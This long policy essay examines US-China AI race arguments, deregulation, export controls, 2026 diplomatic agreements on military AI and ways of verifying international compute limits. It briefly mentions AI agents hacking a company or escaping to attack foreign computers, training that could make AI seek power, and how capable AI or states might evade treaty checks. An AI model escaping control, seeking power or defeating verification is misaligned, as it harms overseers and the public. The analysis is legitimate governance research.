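In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should drop or delay safety rules to win the AI race. People who hold this belief think every month gained does more for national security than any risk reduction from oversight, and they plan to regulate after they win. Abiri accepts that AI is a security problem and doesn't debate whether "arms race" is the right name for the contest. He asks whether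 deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise.

The argument has had mixed success. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The moratorium never became law.

Sacrificing rules for speed makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hurried, lightly governed AI takes away.

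#### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri relies mostly on Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On a leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Chinese developers narrowed the gap even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes their progress to falling costs, openly published models and researchers taking their knowledge to new jobs.

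The lead probably shrank by less than the gap in test scores did. MMLU has a maximum score, so the gap has to shrink as both countries' models approach it.

A short lead can also support either side of the argument. If an advantage lasts only months, a country gains little by giving up its safeguards to get one. But Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks an intelligence explosion could make such a lead decisive, and for anyone who agrees, a close rival is a reason to hurry. Abiri's evidence is a better answer to people who hope for a long commercial or military lead than to Aschenbrenner.

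#### Whether rules slow innovation

China has regulated generative AI since July 2023, and developers must pass a security assessment before they release a model to the public. Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot waited about six months for approval. Once officials had standardised the paperwork, most leading Chinese models got through within weeks.

Abiri's evidence that good rules can speed up innovation is uneven. Companies that completed a British financial regulator's testing scheme attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they were probably stronger to begin with. American regulators' median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows that regulators work faster when they are well resourced, but it doesn't show that review is faster than no review. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors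 named clear regulation as the main catalyst for growth, but the survey was about digital assets, which usually means cryptocurrencies, rather than AI.

He accepts that bad rules can be expensive and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. So the evidence refutes the claim that any safety rule would cripple American AI, but not the weaker claim that rules have a cost.

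How much a rule slows AI also depends on what it covers. A company can keep training its next model while officials assess the last one, so a rule about release may delay sales by months and research by much less. A limit on training would slow research directly. People who oppose a pause can therefore defend the second assumption better than people who oppose safety tests can.

#### Whether fewer rules make a country safer

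Abiri thinks deregulation would leave the United States more exposed to attack. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market. The usual remedies for such fakes are labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms promote content, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. He argues that all three depend on regulation. He is more worried that in the next few years AI will help people make biological weapons, and that governments will by then have dismantled checks such as the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

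American rules for AI developers are limited because they don't bind foreign models, and an attacker might download a comparable Chinese one. But platforms can label fakes, and DNA suppliers can refuse dangerous orders, whichever country's model the attacker used. Deregulation that removed these protections would weaken the United States without slowing China.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the third assumption in November 2026, saying that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI. Better American models may well help defenders, but his claim about attacks is false as stated, since OpenAI's agents had hacked a private company that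 July.

### The argument in Washington

In context, House Speaker Mike Johnson's September 2026 remark about losing the race to China was an objection to Congress holding "some sort of emergency session" on AI, and he argued that legislators needed more time to get the policy right, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Two days later he went further, saying that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

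President Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China", CBS News reported. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports his claim that AI needs only the guardrails that a "STRONG AND SMART" president provides. After meeting President Xi Jinping in November, he said he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". This objection is commercial, and he could make it even if China had no AI industry.

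Senator Ted Cruz gave the most detailed argument. El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* reports that he said China was developing AI at full speed without safety limits, and that most technology leaders put the American lead at about six months. He argued that if the government shut down the American industry, China would catch up in that time and then build a large lead, leaving the United States without the tools to defend itself. He also said that policy had to strike a balance.

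Cruz's arithmetic works for a complete shutdown, but most proposals in Congress at the time were much milder. They included transparency rules, audits and a waiver of antitrust law to let companies coordinate on safety. A rule that delayed American developers by one month would leave them five months ahead. Cruz was also wrong that China had no limits. Many of its rules, however, protect the Communist Party's control of information and give little evidence of how well China guards against losing control of AI.

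Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argued for a pause on the grounds that China is close behind the United States in AI. He said that Chinese companies train their models on American ones, so stopping the most advanced American work would slow China down too. Anthropic's complaints about Chinese copying partly support this claim, though Chinese companies could still catch up with a paused American industry by copying. Casar wanted to combine the pause with an enforceable treaty, and thought American safeguards would show China that the United States was serious about reaching one.

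In his AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told his department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. This is very close to Abiri's definition of the Regulation Sacrifice, but applied to an armed force. Hegseth's ranking of the two risks may be right for a tool that sorts supply orders, where a mistake does little harm and a delay wastes money. For a system that selects targets or plans attacks, the ranking should depend on how badly the system can fail, which officers can't find out without testing it.

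### How each side reads a slowdown

Xi warned in June about losing control of AI, and a month later he said that countries must work together to keep it under human control. He called for safeguards again at the White House in September, while Trump resisted limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But Beijing has not supported a slowdown. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the Chinese government sees the idea as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

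Trump, by contrast, thinks a slowdown would help China. The two governments are mostly talking about different slowdowns, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, as Cruz said, and both countries otherwise advance at the same pace.

| Who stops for six months | American lead afterwards | Who has reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 months | Nobody, on grounds of position |
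| Only the United States | None | The United States |
| Only China | 12 months | China |
| Both | 6 months | China, if it hoped to catch up |

Trump and Cruz object to the second row, where the United States gives up its lead, while Beijing objects to the fourth, where a joint pause preserves it. Each objection is reasonable, but neither applies to the other row. Since the United States would keep its lead in a joint pause, an American official who opposes one needs a different argument, such as that China would cheat. China would have more reason to agree if it got something in return for staying behind, such as access to technology or a promise that the United States would not use the pause to prepare to extend its lead.

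Dario Amodei wrote in his September essay that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and he wanted to keep the restrictions on chip sales. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China.

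Those replies are partly propaganda, and Global Times would probably have criticised a gentler essay too. But its description of the essay was fairly accurate, since Amodei did want the democracies to keep as large a lead as possible. An offer to slow down together means little to the weaker side if the stronger side also promises to keep it weak. Guo didn't say which part of the proposal China might accept. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he says only that all parties should promote open and inclusive development of AI.

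Chinese officials also use the language of threat. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, a senior Chinese security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations had accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony.

Abiri goes further and describes a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice, in which party leaders treat AI as a contest for national survival. His evidence is thin. In the speeches he quotes, Xi calls AI a strategic technology and tells officials to occupy the high ground in it, which suggests a wish to lead, but he doesn't mention survival. Chinese regulators did drop a plan to license all generative AI in advance when they finalised their 2023 rules, but Reuters reported that Beijing wanted to support the industry, which any government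 might do for economic reasons.

### Export controls and trust

The United States restricts chip sales to China partly to keep China's armed forces from using the chips and partly to preserve the American lead. The two reasons affect trust differently. If Washington objected only to military use, Chinese companies might hope to win access by accepting inspections. But Chinese officials who hear that Washington wants to preserve its lead have little to gain from good behaviour, because no change in conduct would satisfy an objection to China's strength.

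The controls might still be worth keeping even though they reduce trust, since they can slow a rival without making American developers rush. Lifting them also might not win much trust, because China was accusing the United States of seeking hegemony well before the current dispute.

Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy, because China was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. David Sacks had hoped that allowing the sales would make China more dependent on American technology, but if Bessent is right, they did not make it much more dependent. Bessent has an interest in this account, since he favoured a harder line than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who supported selling American chips to China.

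Trump gave the main practical argument against tighter controls in the same month. "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," he said, as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent, however, thought Chinese chipmakers were still "many years behind". Abiri makes a point similar to Trump's about DeepSeek, which trained a competitive model for a reported $6 million. It used H800 chips, a type that also fell under American controls. But he acknowledges that the full cost was probably much higher, and one company's success doesn't rule out that Chinese developers would have done better with unlimited chips.

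On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later and still reached a limited understanding on military AI. The new controls may have prevented a larger agreement, though, because Xi had less reason to accept limits on Chinese AI just after the United States had imposed its own.

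### What the two governments agreed

The United States and China reached their first understanding on AI and nuclear weapons in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify compliance. But each government already had a strong interest in keeping its own weapons under human control, so neither lost much by trusting the other.

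After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government said that it and the Trump administration had agreed to hold talks on AI, but the White House did not confirm this. The two countries' teams then discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

On the morning of his summit with Xi on 24 September, Trump said he expected no new guardrails. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026), but Xi's call for safeguards that day suggests otherwise. The two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue"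 and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, officials in Beijing might think the attack was deliberate unless Washington alerted them quickly and they believed the alert.

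Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session by the end of November, and neither government appears to have announced any exchange of testing methods.

The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding on military AI. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first phrase seems to cover all military decisions, while the second covers only major operations. He didn't explain what counted as major, or whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved.

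The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese government's news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Bessent's account may be accurate, but China has not publicly committed to his wording. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

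Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy can. Unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, Liao said, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The United States has similar ambitions. On 30 September Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Both governments could keep a person formally in charge and still build forces in which that person has no time to consider the machine's recommendations.

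Trump went further than Bessent on 20 November, saying that AI "may be too super" and announcing that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. The day before, he had rejected global AI regulation at the Asia-Pacific summit while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's two positions are compatible, because he could accept limits he had negotiated himself and still refuse those set by an international body. The two leaders were due to have another chance to discuss the guardrails at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

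Washington's other agreement of the autumn, the voluntary White House Accord, was with American companies. It could help diplomacy indirectly, because outside auditors might one day provide evidence that a foreign government would believe. But it contains no promise to China about how fast American AI will advance.

So far, the two governments have agreed on steps that don't weaken either one's position in the race. When Bessent was asked how the United States could cooperate with China and still win, he said that human control of military operations had "nothing to do with competition", while in the AI race "we must stay ahead". Abiri finds the same pattern in the earlier Bletchley Declaration, issued at an international AI safety summit in 2023, where the only binding commitment was to meet again. An alert channel or a rule about human control can still prevent a war, but a limit on training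 more capable models would be much harder to agree on because it would affect who leads.

### Whether the framing changes minds

Talk of a race stayed constant in the autumn of 2026 while American policy changed. In mid-September Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and dismissed new guardrails. On 20 November he announced joint guardrails and said "whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference. The race framing therefore can't explain why he changed his mind. KJZZ mentions other possible reasons, including a series of technology outages that led Trump to replace his cyber director, and opposition to data centres among voters of both parties in the midterm elections. The framing may still help explain why the guardrails had no content.

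Survey experiments are better at isolating the effect of a message because researchers randomly choose who reads it. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. Before answering questions about a possible AI arms race with China, some participants read a nationalist message about staying ahead, some read about the dangers of an arms race, some read an appeal to common humanity, and the rest read no message. Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

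The nationalist message had little effect. The warning about an arms race lowered the average score for agreement with more military investment by 27%. None of the messages clearly changed support for cooperation. People's views on military investment were almost unrelated to their views on cooperation, which suggests that most didn't see the two policies as alternatives.

These results don't show that nationalist messages are harmless. With about 500 people in each group, a difference smaller than roughly six percentage points on a yes-or-no question could easily be due to chance. Many participants had probably heard the case for staying ahead of China already, so reading one more paragraph may have had little effect on them. The experiment also took place before most people had used a chatbot, and when few politicians were talking about superintelligence.

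More recent polls show what people want but not what persuaded them. In a 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,000 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The question did not mention China, so the survey can't show how many people would have answered differently if it had. An experiment could test this by adding a sentence about a Chinese lead to the question for a random half of the participants.

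Even a large effect in such an experiment would reveal little about Congress. If 80% of the public already accept slower development in return for safety rules, public fear of China is probably not the main obstacle to a law. The race argument might still persuade legislators, or it might give them a respectable reason for a vote they would have cast anyway to please donors or the president. Neither a poll of the public nor a collection of speeches can show which explanation is right.

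## What a security framing could gain, and the alternatives to it

Treating AI as a security matter could also make people safer. Governments have intelligence agencies, guarded buildings and scientists with security clearances, and they use these more readily against threats to the nation than against faulty products. They might get some of these benefits without bidding for primacy, or even without talking about an enemy.

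### What a security framing can bring

The clearest gain is protection against theft. AI companies probably couldn't yet stop a determined theft attempt by a major state. A company can't easily fix this alone, because it can't check its staff against secret files or learn from intercepted messages who is trying to break in. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends security guidelines for protecting model weights, with a prototype in a government facility.

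Governments also hold much of the knowledge that testers need, and keep it secret. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, a tester has to know which of its answers are right. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 started a classified process for evaluating models' cyberattack capabilities, though according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* the process is still voluntary, contested and incomplete.

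The largest gain from a security framing may be political attention. American politicians who dislike regulating a commercial product may accept rules that make a strategic asset more reliable. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that it is also easier to get one national government to act than a group of governments, so national measures can be a first step towards international ones. They point out that states gave up biological weapons for national security reasons before they negotiated a joint ban.

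### Which gains need an enemy

A simple test is whether a measure would still be worth having if no rival state were developing AI.

| Measure | Is the hazard alone a good enough reason? | What a hostile state adds |
|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Yes | Little |
| Testing models with classified knowledge | Yes | A reason to keep the results secret |
| Protecting weights from criminals | Yes | Little |
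| Protecting weights from foreign spies | Partly | Most of the case for the extra cost |
| Restricting chip exports | Partly, if chips might reach careless developers | Most of the case |
| Racing to superintelligence | No | Nearly all of the case |

Protecting model weights from spies assumes an adversary, but that adversary can be an ordinary thief rather than a threat to the nation's existence. The benefits can also reach other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that if the United States made its companies protect their weights from China, terrorists would also find it harder to get the models.

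Of the possible gains, political attention depends most on having an enemy. Drug makers and airlines accept inspections that have nothing to do with a foreign threat, but many of the rules requiring them came only after people had died. Legislators who wait for a similar disaster with AI may act too late, and fear of China could make them act sooner. This is probably the best argument for naming an enemy. But the same fear that leads legislators to vote for better security may also lead them to vote against a delay.

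### Threat language and risk language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American texts, and their analysis helps show how the two kinds of argument differ. They searched government department websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI alongside national security, technological risk or emerging threats. They added statements by scientific groups and independent experts, and articles from CNN and the New York Times. Each text had to come through a recognised channel and from someone with the authority or influence to shape public debate. They drew their first codes from securitisation theory and added more after a first reading. They don't report whether a second reader would have coded the passages the same way.

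Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish threat language and risk language from ordinary politics, in which people weigh one good against another. Threat language justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy, while risk language justifies precautions. They count risk language as a form of securitisation, but by the definition used here it is closer to regulation, because it doesn't need an emergency.

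Their sharpest contrast is between a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and President Biden's 2023 executive order. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codes in the commission's report and 1.60% of those in the order. "Regulation" made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times.

The researchers suggest that an institution's job shapes its language, but they also consider the sitting president's politics. The two texts can't separate these explanations, because a security commission wrote one under Trump and the White House issued the other under Biden. Trump's 2020 order on the government's own use of AI is more useful because it mostly used risk language, which suggests that a document's purpose matters as well as who is president. If so, politicians who want AI safety rules may get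 different rules depending on whether they give the work to a defence committee or a civilian regulator.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that risk language can spread a vague, permanent insecurity and make people accept danger as normal.

### Whether predicting securitisation helps to cause it

In March 2025, a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Anton Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* objected to a common assumption in writing about AI policy, that the national security agencies will take over and the only question is how they should do it. Leicht uses "securitisation" to mean moving decisions about AI from companies and civilian officials to the security agencies. He places technologies on a scale of securitisation, with aircraft carriers at one end and the internet near the other.

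Leicht thinks several groups gain by predicting this shift. Leading AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, and defence contractors could win long-term business. Safety advocates hope that Republicans will listen to a security argument. Others predict government intervention simply to convey how powerful AI will become. Think tanks and officials hear these predictions and prepare for what they take to be a trend. Leicht joked about the rush to rename safety institutes a month after Britain had renamed its own the AI Security Institute. Few people ask whether the shift is desirable, and these preparations move money and attention towards security until the prediction comes true.

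Leicht argued that the shift had not gone nearly as far as people claimed. Defence contracts for AI were a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget, and he saw no sign that it was hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a huge scale. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. China's government was treating AI more like car manufacturing than like its arms industry. Leicht also expected private money to slow any takeover, since investors were already paying for rapid progress.

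His description of China still looks right. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan reported that Chinese policymakers were more focused on efficient models, wider adoption and AI in physical machines than on AGI.

Only part of Leicht's description of the United States still holds. Four months after he wrote, the White House called dominance in AI a national security imperative. By early 2026 the Pentagon was demanding to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose and punishing the company for refusing. But companies still pay for, train and own the leading models, and the autumn's White House Accord is voluntary. AI has moved towards the aircraft carrier on Leicht's scale but is still far from it.

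It is much less clear that predictions caused the move. AI systems also became far better at hacking during those months, which would have interested the security agencies anyway. A record of officials citing the predictions when they decided to act would be better evidence.

Leicht's warning about reversibility applies whatever caused the shift. Once officials classify information and contractors come to rely on the Pentagon, he thinks the shift will be very hard to reverse. Outside experts also lose influence, because officials can answer that the critics haven't seen the secret evidence. This is a good reason to choose measures that a later government could undo.

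### Three alternatives if the rival is dangerous

Critics of racing for AI primacy can make their task too easy by assuming that China is harmless. Their argument is better tested by assuming that a rival would dominate other countries if it could.

| Alternative | If the rival accepts limits | If the rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Defend humanity | Nobody builds superintelligence | Other states must pressure or force it to stop |
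| Regulate AI like other risky products | Both countries make their own AI safer | It can pull ahead |
| Defend the nation without seeking primacy | Each side can spend less on defence | The nation tries to stay strong enough to refuse its demands |

**Defending humanity.** In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run AI, so that nobody builds superintelligence. This addresses the threat from a dangerous rival by forbidding superintelligence instead of trying to build it first. But the cap has to be enforced, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour cooperation, find few concrete proposals for doing so. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Sanctions might not deter a government that expected superintelligence to let it rule the world, and the next step could be the sabotage that MAIM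 relies on.

Governments can also appeal to humanity to justify emergency powers. A government that claims to defend everybody can treat any opponent as a danger to the human race, whereas one that claims to defend its own nation still has to answer to the foreigners it harms. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention mass surveillance to detect dangerous technologies, a possibility that Bostrom discussed in 2019. Surveillance of AI would probably have to grow, since each improvement in efficiency lets people do more with fewer chips. Inspectors who begin with large data centres might end up watching small offices. Appeals to humanity therefore need Floyd's tests for starting and ending an emergency as much as a bid for primacy does.

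**Ordinary regulation** carries less of this danger, because courts and legislatures keep their usual powers. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at the same time, and would exempt safer designs, which would give companies a financial reason to build them. An American court can't do much about a Chinese military laboratory, though. Regulation can reduce the damage from foreign AI, for example through DNA screening, but it wouldn't stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

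**Limited defence** means protecting model weights, hardening power grids and computer networks, keeping a nuclear deterrent that can survive an attack, and staying close enough in AI to resist coercion. Aguirre thinks "Tool AI", which lacks the dangerous combination of autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence, could provide much of this defence. It could find software flaws or speed up vaccine research without being able to escape human control. He may be right about most threats, but tools might not be enough against a superintelligence that a rival managed to control. Staying close to a rival in AI also wouldn't keep a state safe if even a very small lead were decisive.

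A policy of keeping pace can also turn into a race by accident. Suppose two countries have equally strong AI, but each keeps overestimating the other's by 10% and trying to match it. Both go from 100 to 110, then to 121, and after eight rounds both have more than doubled their strength, though neither wanted a lead. Limited defence therefore needs good intelligence about the rival and officials who don't exaggerate what they find.

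Deterrence by threat of sabotage might delay AI progress, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it could stop it permanently, because attacks on large data centres would not prevent researchers from finding more efficient methods. They also worry that states in such a standoff would train AI to prevail over an enemy, which could encourage the AI to seek power.

A government could combine these alternatives by regulating AI and defending itself now, without anyone else's consent, while trying to negotiate limits with its rival. The negotiations would depend on whether each side could check what the other was doing.

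### What verification would have to show

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a strict agreement under which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather their AI chips in monitored data centres, track every new chip and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors would have to establish that each country was using its declared chips as it claimed and that it had no large undeclared stock.

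Declared chips would be easier to monitor than undeclared ones. Inspectors could watch the machines, measure their power use and rerun samples of their work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips could detect training hidden among ordinary use, mostly within a day. The method works for synchronous training, in which the chips proceed in step. If inspectors still had doubts, they could insist that the chips be turned off.

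Baker and colleagues propose six largely separate layers of checks. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, devices that read traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. If each layer had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, the six together would catch it 98% of the time. But the technical layers still need substantial research before they can resist a determined state. Without them, the three human layers would catch about 88% of violations on the same assumption. Even that figure is optimistic, because a government that had picked a small, loyal team might defeat all three at once.

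#### Hidden chips

New chips are fairly easy to track, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones and the machinery used to produce them. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but roughly a million would still be unaccounted for.

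Whether a hidden cluster matters depends on its size and on the treaty's limit. The table gives each cluster's size as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power, assuming each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The limits of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations come from proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

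| Hidden cluster | What might reveal it from above | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chips | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 chips | Coolers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 chips | Cooling towers too large for the building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
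| 100,000 chips | A very large site that is difficult to hide | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites can usually find a site of 10,000 chips or more if nobody has tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that inspectors couldn't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Stricter limits would be harder to enforce, but looser ones would allow more dangerous models. To break a limit of 10²⁷ operations within a year, a cheat would need around 80,000 hidden chips, but to break a limit of 10²⁴ it would need fewer than 100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that uses the lower limit, would require even small clusters of chips to be moved into declared facilities.

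#### Better algorithms

The computing power needed for a given level of capability also keeps falling, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. A dangerous model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ after about 6.3 years at the slow rate, or 1.7 years at the fast one. Inspectors who began by monitoring huge data centres under a treaty would then have to find hardware small enough to fit in shipping containers.

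Barnett concludes that governments would have to restrict some AI research to make a slowdown last more than a few months. Research is much harder to monitor than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a state might develop a forbidden method on a small secret cluster and use it later in a large, declared training run. Inspectors could review the large run for unfamiliar methods, but they would miss a method so efficient that the state didn't need a large run.

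Inspectors might instead interview leading researchers and notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme. This is more practical than it sounds because few people can advance frontier AI, but it would stop working if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Developers have other ways around a limit on training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists giving a model more time to reason, distilling a stronger model, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. None of these necessarily shows up as a large training run.

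#### Secrets and incentives

Some people think the two governments could begin without new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading companies, with permission to read code, messages and records of computer use. They could enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems improving AI without human direction. This would probably work well at the companies they visited, but it would do little about a military site they weren't allowed to enter, and they would still have to find any hidden chips.

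Inspections under a joint pause would also expose trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that little would change, because states can already steal them, but a rival that occasionally steals some secrets learns much less than one whose inspectors can read the code every day. A joint pause would preserve the American lead only if the inspections did not reveal enough for the rival to catch up.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks this conflict could get worse as monitoring improves, since the AI that detects a violation can also infer military or commercial secrets from the same data. He recalls the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not science alone. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which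 were the hardest to verify. Opponents of an AI treaty could similarly treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that no treaty would work.

Daley also points out that verification can't make a country want to stop. A country that expects its lead to become decisive has little reason to accept even a system that only warns its rival about large training runs.

Current proposals leave other problems open. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen if one caught the other cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that highly capable AI couldn't defeat. Nobody knows how to prove that a state has deleted a model. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary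 portable drive, so a state that had trained a dangerous model could never convince its rival that no copies remained.

Inspectors would therefore have to catch a forbidden training run before it finished. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. For nuclear tests, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out the verification methods that a later treaty adopted. IFP wants the United States to use its new dialogue with China to start preparing for verification. But according to Asia Society, neither government has yet put one institution clearly in charge of evaluating advanced AI.
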